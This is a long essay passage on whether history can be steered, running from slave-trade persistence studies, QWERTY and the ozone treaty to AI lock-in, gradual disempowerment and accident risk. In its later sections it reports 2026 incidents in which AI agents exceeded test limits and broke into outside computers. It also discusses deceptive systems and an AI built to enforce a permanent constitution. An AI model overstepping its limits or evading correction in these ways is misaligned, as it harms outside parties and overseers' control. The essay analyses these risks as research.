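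The African slave trades depended much more on human decisions. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn, who also studied the plough, used shipping records and documents of captives' ethnic origins to estimate how many people traders took from each part of Africa between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people relative to their land area tend to be the poorest today.

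Those countries may have been poor to begin with, and so easier to raid. To test this, Nunn used each country's distance from the places where buyers wanted slaves, such as the plantations of Brazil and the Caribbean. Being closer to them made a country more likely to lose people, but there is no obvious other reason why it should make the country poor. The link between losing people to the trade and being poor later still held. In 2011 Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon reported that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the trade are less likely to trust their neighbours, relatives and local government, which may explain the link.

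### Whether these findings are real

Nearly all research of this kind faces a serious criticism. Kelly pointed out in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that nearby places tend to be alike. If two unrelated things are both more common in the north of a country, they will appear to be connected. A comparison of 250 towns may also provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring towns largely repeat each other.

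Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, tested how misleading this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value, generated separately so that neither could affect the other. A sound statistical test should give a false positive in about 5% of such cases, but a common test that ignores the similarity of neighbouring towns gave one in 38%.

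They then repeated one of the main calculations from each of 30 published studies, including those on the plough, the slave trades and mistrust. Their first correction was simple. In worldwide studies they allowed for each country's region and distance from the equator, and in smaller ones for each place's latitude and longitude. The result is usually given as a p-value, the probability of seeing a connection at least this strong if none existed, and by convention it should be below 0.05:

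| Study | Original p-value | After the simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| The plough and women's work | below 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Slave exports and income | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Slave exports and mistrust | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Ten of the 30 results failed the conventional test after this change, which still leaves out much of the similarity between neighbours. When Conley and Kelly allowed for that too, only 2 of the 30 passed, and 2 more passed at the weaker 0.10 threshold. In two thirds of the studies, the effect was reversed in at least one part of the area studied.

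Conley and Kelly stress, however, that they have not disproved any particular study. They tested one calculation from each, and a real effect can fail a test if the data are too weak to reveal it. They conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

The plough study also has evidence that this test leaves out. For example, Alesina and colleagues found similar effects when they compared districts of the same country, which a general difference between Africa and Asia can't explain. But their evidence on immigrants' children is less independent than it looks. Although the children live in one place, their families came from neighbouring countries and may have passed on something else that those countries have in common.

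The studies make it plausible that some historical differences last for centuries, but they don't show that this is common. They are also a poor guide to what a well-meaning person could have done, because traders and plantation owners were pursuing profit and nobody intended to make Africans less trusting centuries later.

### The dispute over the keyboard

Technical standards make it easier to separate the effects of human choices from those of soil and climate. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David used in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to argue that an accident early in a technology's history can permanently lock in an inferior design.

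By David's account, the inventors of the typewriter arrived at the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s while trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought more of them because typists knew the layout, so each new user gave others more reason to adopt it. Later machines no longer jammed in the same way, but by then switching was too expensive for any one typist or firm. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and the US Navy reported in the 1940s that it could recover the cost of retraining typists within ten working days.

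Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed nearly all of this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and poorly documented, and noted that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had apparently been involved in them. A more careful government trial in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that QWERTY had beaten real competitors in its early years, when rival keyboards took part in public typing contests.

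Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on typing speeds. But they dispute whether QWERTY did any harm, not whether it has lasted, which it has for about 150 years. If the layouts are about equally good, it is easier to believe that another could have won.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of lasting early choice, and their distinctions are useful for much more than keyboards. The first kind does no harm. People come to regret the second, though nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people could have recognised and chosen a better option. The two economists thought the third kind was rare, because someone who can see that a standard is inferior can usually profit by replacing it.

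That argument works better for keyboards than for harms to people outside the market, such as pollution. Still, it shows that path dependence does not always mean someone could have steered the outcome. In the 1870s, nobody yet typed by touch with all ten fingers, so a reformer would not have known which layout to promote.

### When people tried to steer

Sometimes people have set out to change how a technology or an institution would develop. Five cases (the last of them a group) give a sense of how often this worked:

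| | Could it have gone otherwise? | Has the result lasted? | Did people foresee the effects? | Did it turn on a few people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Disputed | Yes, in law | Yes, in the main | A few began it, but many carried it |
| Baruch Plan | Doubtful | No, it failed | Yes | Yes, including Stalin |
| Asilomar meeting | Yes, at least for a time | Partly | Partly | Yes |
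| Montreal Protocol | Yes, at least in timing | So far | Yes | To a large extent |
| Technologies declined | Often | For decades | Sometimes | It varies |

For an Englishman in 1780, the best opportunity to change the world permanently may have been campaigning against slavery rather than working on steam power. In 1787 twelve men met in London and founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and began freeing the slaves in most of its empire in 1834. The last country to abolish slavery was Mauritania, in 1981.

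Historians disagree about whether abolition would have happened anyway. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when it became less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving in 1807, when Parliament gave up a valuable trade. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the abolition campaign to unusual circumstances, especially the American Revolution, which made the British anxious about their moral reputation. MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the end of slavery was far from inevitable.

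Some comparisons support this view. The Dutch had a modern commercial economy but hardly any popular movement against slavery, and they kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Industrial economies can also use forced labour, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later did on an enormous scale. On the other hand, Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, before the London society existed, and in 1791 the enslaved people of what is now Haiti began the revolt that freed them. Abolition looks less like an accident if several places reached it by different routes. But people and ideas were constantly crossing the Atlantic, so these cases weren't independent of each other, as the beginnings of farming in Mexico and China were.

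Abolition probably comes closest to showing that a small group can steer history. The campaigners didn't have to predict the distant future to know that slavery was terrible, and the legal change has lasted. But the twelve men who founded the British campaign's committee could not have done it alone. In 1792 almost 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and slave revolts made slavery more expensive to defend.

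In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a proposal for controlling atomic energy, known as the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, beginning with uranium mining. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

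A group of scientists led by James Franck warned in June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, that using the bomb would probably start an arms race, so lack of foresight was not the main problem. Very few people made the decisions, but one of them was Stalin, who had already ordered an urgent bomb programme. It is hard to imagine inspections that both he and the US Senate would have accepted. When rivals each have a veto, well-meaning outsiders may be unable to change an outcome even if only a few people control it.

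Later efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped. So did American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments came to look safer than people had feared.

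Garfinkel suggested to Lempel that early discussion of genetic engineering may have established useful norms decades before they were needed. Lempel thought some had survived, but others were out of date and failed to cover experiments that many people consider dangerous. Both men said they didn't know the case well. The Asilomar meeting shows that a small group can pause a technology and write its first rules. It is weaker evidence of lasting benefit, because there may have been no disaster to prevent. The scientists were also responding to experiments that had already begun, so the meeting is not much of a precedent for acting long in advance.

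**The ozone layer.** Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2065.

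This is the clearest success of the five. Scientists predicted the harm correctly, governments acted on the warning, and the treaty has held for almost 40 years. But conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and no country gained military power by cheating. If governments had not acted in 1987, growing damage would probably have forced them to act later. The treaty's main effect may therefore have been to prevent several decades of harm.

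In 1930, someone who wanted refrigeration to go well would have had no reason to oppose CFCs, and might have promoted them as the safer choice. The opportunity to steer came more than 40 years after the invention of CFCs, when scientists understood the danger. This gives some support to Garfinkel's doubts about how much individuals can steer a technology early in its development, but it also suggests that they can have influence later.

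In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, lists technologies that societies declined to pursue, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering, and a good deal of nuclear power and medical research. One of her more troubling examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a common family of bacteria. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines for about three decades, although the infections kill hundreds of thousands of people a year.

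Grace's examples count against the idea that people always build whatever is possible and useful. Nuclear power shows how much politics can matter. France gets most of its electricity from it, while Germany, a neighbour with similar wealth and access to the same technology, closed its last reactors in 2023.

The examples are weaker evidence that anyone can steer a technology permanently. Most of the restraints are only a few decades old, and some have already failed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although he went to prison for it and other scientists condemned him. A technology is also easier to give up when there is a substitute or little demand for it. Few people want to clone themselves, but a country without industry would have been poor and easy to conquer. And as the vaccine shows, stopping a technology does not always do good.

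### Why successful steering is hard to see

Garfinkel's examples of transformative technologies, such as steel and the steam engine, are on his list because they transformed the world. If people had successfully suppressed a technology that could have been equally important, it would not be on the list. So a list of history's biggest technologies will tend to make technology look unstoppable, whether or not it is.

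Prevented disasters raise a similar problem, because later generations may decide that the danger was never serious. The ozone layer is an exception because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without any regulation of CFCs. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about two thirds of the ozone in that world would have disappeared by 2065. There is no comparable model of a world without the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Asilomar guidelines.

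Still, history may not be full of hidden successes. People also claim credit for preventing things that would never have happened. Researchers who look for the legacies of past events have more reason to publish when they find one, which makes the past look more influential than it was. Lists of technologies that people turned down leave out the many cases in which campaigners objected and people went ahead anyway.

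A fairer test would start with technologies that people considered important before anyone knew how they would turn out, and count how often someone tried to steer them, how often it worked, and how long the results lasted. The handful of cases here can't provide those figures. They do suggest that steering is easier when the harm is specific, few people are responsible and a tolerable alternative exists, and much harder when giving up the technology means falling behind a rival.

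## How AI could settle outcomes for the very long run

In his 2020 question-and-answer thread, Garfinkel gave two reasons why nobody could have steered the shift to farming. First, there were many rival communities, and none could control the others or make promises they could rely on, so none could stop farming from spreading. Second, customs and institutions change over time. A few religions and philosophies have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered forms, but he knew of no formal political institution that had stayed largely intact for more than a few thousand years.

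AI could weaken both competition between communities and the drift of customs as obstacles to lasting control. If progress is sudden and concentrated, one community might become so much stronger than the others that it no longer has to do whatever competition rewards. If people eventually leave most decisions to machines, whoever designed the machines might have a lasting influence, because software doesn't have to change over time as customs do. Owning a steam engine, by contrast, didn't let a manufacturer decide what later generations would want.

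This is only a possibility, and AI could also have permanent effects in other ways. Garfinkel's 2018 talk covered three routes: instability, lock-in and accidents.

### War or collapse without recovery

The worry about instability starts with countries competing for the economic and military benefits of AI. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel explained how this could lead to nuclear war. Two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each can strike back after an attack. AI might help one country find the other's missiles, or guide underwater drones that follow the other's submarines. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has more reason to use them early in a crisis. Autonomous weapons could also open fire by mistake, and the other side's autonomous weapons could respond before any human understood what was happening.

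Garfinkel listed several other dangers in his talk. War may be more likely when one country is overtaking another, or when governments misjudge unfamiliar weapons. Unemployment and inequality could damage political institutions at home, and terrorists might be able to do far more harm.

A war would do permanent harm only if it killed everyone or caused a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Garfinkel thought both unlikely because killing virtually everyone seems hard, complex civilisations arose independently several times, and new ones eventually followed the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome. But those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere kept skills and crops that the survivors' descendants could use. Anyone looking back at history is also bound to find that humanity survived, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems.

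A war could also have permanent effects through its result. If great powers fought while they were developing AGI, the winner might decide what the machines enforced afterwards. The war would then determine whose choices were locked in, and the lock-in would make them permanent.

Garfinkel's main reservation was that hardly anyone had studied these risks, so nobody should assume that AI will make the world less stable. He also asked whether someone who wants to prevent a great-power war should work on AI at all. He told Lempel and colleagues that hypersonic missiles, which are very hard to intercept, might be just as destabilising over the next couple of decades. New weapons have arguably not been the main cause of changes in the risk of war, and relations between the United States and China, or the choice of a president, may matter more. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument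 and still do more good in a foreign ministry than in AI governance.

### What counts as lock-in

Some political and technical choices last a long time. Garfinkel's examples include the US Constitution, the order that followed the Second World War and the influence of Confucius in China. He thought early decisions about AI might last in a similar way, for instance by creating the bodies that regulate it or the standard methods for building it. But he could find very few cases of anything lasting for thousands of years. Ancient Egypt was powerful for that long and has little influence today. He doubted that anyone would make irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid.

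*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that AGI would change this. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes are still reasonably likely afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. They might end up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and nobody powerful is likely to adopt any others.

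Under this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. In an example from William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI is created. The system of government might change dramatically over time in either case, but which country won could still affect how good the future is likely to be.

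The definition is a little too broad for judging leverage, since uncertainty can also fall when people learn what was already settled. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. These requirements resemble Garfinkel's three conditions for leverage. MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and other very long-lasting path dependence.

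### An AI with a constitution to enforce

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to run institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill explains how this might work by imagining a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

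1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AI the means to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AI, and stop anyone from building robots that are not loyal to it.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
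4. As the working AIs learn and change, reload the original and have it check that they still have the same goals.

Step 4 addresses disputes over what a constitution means, a problem that every written constitution has had. American judges still argue about what the framers meant, and MacAskill compares this scheme to letting them call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask.

A rough calculation shows why storing copies could make an institution last so long. Suppose there are ten copies, each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the failures are independent, and machines replace lost copies at the end of the year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so the chance of losing them all at some point in a trillion years is about one in 100 million. The numbers are invented, but they could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion, because each extra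 copy cuts the yearly risk a hundredfold.

The assumption that copies fail independently matters much more, because a worldwide war or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this when they claim that such an institution could be stable enough that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

Storing information reliably is ordinary engineering, but the other steps are harder. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a complicated goal and be sure that it has exactly that goal, and a regime that got this slightly wrong might preserve the mistake forever. The original AI would also have to judge a world it had never seen, using evidence that others had gathered, so even if it was faithful to its goal, it could reach the wrong verdict if someone lied to it.

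Step 2 is mainly political, because somebody first has to acquire the power. One way would be a coup. Coups have always depended on soldiers and officials who go along with them, and AI could do their jobs. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online essay about routes to lock-in, describes this idea as convincing but new, with little empirical work behind it.

The scheme doesn't strictly require control of the whole world. A single country could carry it out at home, and the result would last if that country could keep its share of power. Two rivals could also sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides would enforce. Each would have to inspect the other's systems to be sure of their goals, which would require understanding how such systems work inside far better than anyone does now. MacAskill thinks some treaties of this kind would benefit both sides because they could prevent a war.

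### What has ended earlier regimes

Rulers have always tried to make their systems last. MacAskill argues that the usual reasons for failure are ones that technology could remove:

| What has upset earlier regimes | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Minds that run on computers, or medicine that stops ageing |
| The next generation has different values | The ability to choose the values of new AIs and new people |
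| People change their minds | The ability to fix one's own beliefs and preferences |
| New inventions shift power | A point at which people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover |
| Leaders make mistakes, or disasters strike | Much better forecasting and planning |
| Rivals compete or invade | One dominant power, or weapons that strongly favour the defender |

Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a year. If Mary had not aged, or if her heir had been designed to agree with her, England might have stayed Catholic. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

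A government that could design its citizens wouldn't even need to watch them, because it would know they would never rebel. Less sinister uses of the same technology might also make a society's values permanent. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who don't fully share their parents' views. If so, parents who give every child the best values of their own day could end that progress without a dictator. Adults might also make their own values permanent. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and communities could pressure their members to do so.

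Settlers might divide up space permanently with nobody in charge. If they could easily defend a star system, whoever reached it first might keep it, and the initial division would greatly influence later ownership. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. This is much more speculative than the rest, since it depends on how wars between star systems would go.

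A regime wouldn't need all this technology from the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can probably stay in power for 10 years and who use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". They reach it only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, they have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take a little over 10,000 years, and they are certain to lose power eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

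Many regimes have wanted to entrench their ideology by eliminating rivals. MacAskill cites Stalin's purges and the Khmer Rouge, which abolished religion in Cambodia and purged its own ranks. But the Khmer Rouge fell within four years, when Vietnam invaded. A regime can last indefinitely only if the threat from its enemies shrinks faster than its opportunities to fail accumulate, and no regime has achieved that yet.

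### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Suppose the long-run future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds today are even. An expected fall of a third could mean that by 2100 the chance of an excellent future will have moved to roughly 79% or 21%. That would be a large change, but either outcome would still be possible.

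MacAskill presents the figure as his own view. He supports the general claim with a series of judgments about what is likely:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance of AGI on one definition stood at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.
- He thinks it more likely than not that AGI would lead to explosive progress in technology and industry.
- If progress keeps accelerating, a small lead can become a decisive one, so he expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than the others.
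- Its leaders would want to protect their position during the upheaval, and would want this even more if they expected to live indefinitely.

All four steps are less likely to happen together than any one of them is alone. If each had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 24%. But some of MacAskill's mechanisms don't depend on all four. Designed successors, for example, could have lasting effects without a dominant power.

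The third also includes everything determined by chance, rivalry and the ambitions of a few leaders, and an outside researcher or donor may be unable to affect much of that.

### Objections to permanent lock-in

The most obvious objection is that societies have never stopped changing. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. While the wheel spins, nobody can predict where the ball will go, but it always ends up in a slot. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks past change guarantees future change, but it doesn't show that history is like a roulette wheel. Friction stops the ball, and MacAskill's argument needs something that would similarly stop societies from changing.

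The technologies MacAskill lists are meant to help a regime last, but some of them may arrive late. A surge of new inventions would make the world less predictable before there was nothing left to invent, and a regime would first have to survive the worst of the upheaval. MacAskill expects the upheaval to push leaders to secure their positions quickly. He may be right that they would try, but that is weaker evidence that they would succeed.

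The economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this argument, which appeared in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it, and it still tends to decay. Immortality is also not enough to take over the world, because immortals could go on competing. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that might lead to permanent control is a sudden jump in which a single AI soon far surpasses all of humanity, and he doubts that this will happen.

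The constitutional scheme partly answers his point about values. Firms and software change largely because people decide to change them, and under the scheme a copy of the original AI would check every change. But people usually have reasons for making these changes. A company that had kept its 1950 methods would have lost its customers, and an AI that refused to adapt might lose to one that did. So a fixed constitution is safe only if rivals can't outcompete the AI that follows it.

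MacAskill's later essay suggests ways to settle long-run outcomes without a sudden jump, such as binding treaties or weapons that favour the defender. It is less clear whether one group could pull far enough ahead. A questioner in Garfinkel's 2020 thread suggested that the leading group might be months ahead even in a fairly smooth scenario, and wondered whether that would be enough. Garfinkel answered that the smoother AI progress is, the harder it becomes to explain how one group would get far ahead, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be. The importance of a lead depends largely on how fast AI improves, since a few months matter little at today's growth rates but might matter enormously during an explosion.

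Hanson also notes that a power that ruled Earth would still face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the words "for ever", but a billion years is long enough for any practical purpose.

Hanson's more important warning is that working to prevent lock-in could help cause it. MacAskill's book proposes ways to keep the future open, including international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous and a long period of debate before humanity does anything irreversible. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might freeze the world's values, a danger he says MacAskill doesn't consider. Competition might also settle values eventually, by favouring whichever ones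 spread best, but Hanson guesses that central regulation would settle them much faster.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that values might become much more stable once people had written them into software and stepped back from running things. But he was unsure how much of what people do today would still matter by then if they handed over control slowly. He observed that states seem to have a half-life. If a rule about AI had an even chance of surviving each century, it would have an 87% chance of lasting long enough to influence a handover 20 years from now, but only about a one in 1,000 chance if the handover took 1,000 years.

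MacAskill could reply that an early choice may matter by shaping later ones. If the United States leads the development of superintelligent AI, and AGI then enforces institutions based on liberal ideas, he thinks the framers of the US Constitution will have helped steer the very long run in a direction they would have liked. But nobody in 1787 could have planned for that. Garfinkel's objection is much weaker if AGI arrives within a few decades, but it still applies to some extent, because people could go on making the important decisions long after machines were able to.

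### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over the economy, the state and other systems that society depends on.

People influence institutions partly through votes, laws and other explicit controls, and partly because institutions can't work without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff. If AI does this work instead, both kinds of influence may weaken. If machines replaced most workers because they were cheaper, the government would collect most of its revenue from AI businesses and very little from wages, so it would have less reason to care whether ordinary people prosper. It could also keep order with machines instead of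 soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

This could become permanent because people need influence to win back influence. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compared it to the decline of monarchy. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but many of their successors ended up as figureheads with a very small share of the new wealth. On this view, democracy may prove to be a brief exception. It spread around the time industry made ordinary people more useful, and it might not survive if they stopped being useful.

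*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, traces them to the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume, because a slow decline would give people years to notice and object, and they would start with most of the votes and nearly all the legal power. Still, people can watch a problem develop for decades without solving it, as they have with climate change.

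Competition is a bigger obstacle to steering this outcome. A country that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind one that doesn't, just as foragers lost ground to farmers. So gradual disempowerment could be very important and long-lasting, but leave any one country, let alone any one person, little room to change it. Kulveit and colleagues say that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. The case for individual leverage is weaker here than for the coup or the constitution, where a few decisions could settle the outcome.

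### Accidents with advanced systems

The argument from accidents starts from the difficulty of making an AI system behave as its designers want in every situation. If companies and governments give such systems more power and responsibility, these failures do more damage. Garfinkel traced the extreme version of the argument mainly to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that version, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other system or person, and its designers give it a simple goal. In a deliberately silly example, a factory owner tells the system to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources to do so, and it stops people from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips.

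Such an accident would be permanent if it killed everyone, or if the system became too powerful for anyone to correct. But MacAskill points out that a permanent loss for humanity would not necessarily leave our part of the universe empty. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. If people died out while most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a new civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle the region.

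If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. So if the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less in the long run than it first appears. MacAskill gives this figure as an example. He expects most people to judge an AI's civilisation to be worse than a human one, and they probably would. But people who judge this way are claiming to know which kind of civilisation is better, so they can't also dismiss lock-in by saying that nobody could know that.

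Garfinkel had several doubts about the accident argument. He thought massive jumps in one system's abilities were implausible, or at least that nobody had shown otherwise. Also, developers in the argument build a very capable system and then choose its goal, whereas in machine learning, training shapes goals and abilities together. He wrote in the 2020 thread that someone who trained a cleaning robot to care only about dust would probably see the mistake before the robot could open a door, and in any case long before it could take over the world.

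In his view, a catastrophic accident under gradual progress would therefore require two failures. Training methods that looked promising would have to produce systems willing to kill people on a vast scale, and people would have to miss the problem until such a system was able to do it. He doubted that either would happen. If a method tended to produce deceptive systems, for example, he expected people to catch some of them in failed or harmless deceptions first. He was answering a questioner who suggested that a system might look safe while it was weaker than people and behave differently once it was no longer weaker, and that no test can reproduce being the most powerful agent on Earth.

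In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted without authorisation. In some, agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into the computers of outside organisations. These cases provide some evidence for the causal chain, because its first step has now happened. Capable systems have taken serious actions that their developers didn't intend, at companies that employ many safety researchers.

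These were failures of control, and people recovered from them. That fits Garfinkel's prediction that smaller failures would come before catastrophic ones. It fits less well with the hope that people would spot problems before any harm was done, because some of the companies learned about the break-ins only afterwards. The incidents don't show that an agent wanted lasting power or could have kept it. When a company tests an agent's ability to hack, the agent may break into the wrong computer only because someone set up the test badly.

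Recovery from these incidents does not show that people could recover from a worse one. In 2026 people still ran the data centres, networks and organisations that the agents attacked, so they could shut the agents down and repair the damage. Recovery would be harder if AI systems ran most of these and the failure had spread to the systems people relied on for the repair.

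## Whether the long-run effects of acting now can be foreseen

AI could settle some outcomes for a very long time, and people may still be able to influence which ones. But that doesn't help someone who can't tell which actions would lead to better outcomes. Strict national rules on AI, for example, might prevent a disaster, or might let a more reckless country take the lead.

Suppose an action improves the long-run future by an amount *V* if the person taking it has judged correctly, and makes it worse by *V* if she hasn't. If she is right with probability *p*, the expected value of the action is:

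*pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* = (2*p* − 1)*V*

Suppose an action will either improve the long-run future by an amount *V* or worsen it by the same amount. If someone is 50% confident that it will be an improvement, the action's expected value is zero. The expected value rises to a tenth of *V* at 55% confidence, half at 75%, and four fifths at 90%. Below 50%, the action does harm on average.

If an action has a 55% chance of doing enormous good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of that good, which is still enormous. Raising the chance of success to 60% doubles the expected value, which is as good as doubling the budget, while lowering it to 50% removes all of it. Justifying the action therefore takes evidence good enough to tell 55% from 50%. Many failed projects do no harm, which raises the expected value. But if a mistake would do twice as much harm as a success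 would do good, the action has to succeed two thirds of the time just to break even.

### How far ahead people can predict

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives several reasons for pessimism about long-range prediction. Experts on politics and economics often predict little better than chance, and in Philip Tetlock's research their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. But their accuracy stayed significantly above chance, so Tetlock may have overstated his case when he concluded that nobody can predict anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

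Practice doesn't help much either. A doctor finds out within weeks whether a treatment worked, but as Garfinkel said in his talk, someone trying to influence the very long run can hardly tell how well she is doing, because the long run hasn't happened yet. She could be wrong for her entire career without any sign of it.

Tarsney thinks the main obstacle to influencing the far future is lack of knowledge rather than lack of power. He imagines someone with ordinary abilities who knows the probability of every possible outcome of each action open to her. She could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and institutions, and persuade them to follow it by including enough new theorems and surprising but correct predictions. The Englishman of 1780 could have used such a book to influence the future too.

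### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use the term cluelessness for having no good grounds to judge whether the total long-run effects of an action are good or bad. James Lenman gave the best-known example in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). A bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and some two thousand years later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Most of what we do has remote effects like this. Delaying a stranger for a minute can change when he conceives a child, and so which child he has, and the differences multiply with every generation. Lenman concluded that if the right action is the one with the best total consequences, we almost never know which action is right.

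Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replies that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is mostly harmless. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would produce a tyrant than that killing her would. The unknown effects of each choice cancel out in expectation, so he could decide based on what he knew, which was that she would die unless he spared her.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children from malaria. This may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. Either change could be good or bad for economic growth, the climate and political stability. These effects aren't random, so you can't assume that they cancel out. A probability of 50% doesn't describe your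 uncertainty either. If the odds were exactly even, any small extra reason should settle the matter, but a 1% drop in the price of nets wouldn't settle whether a larger population is good in the long run.

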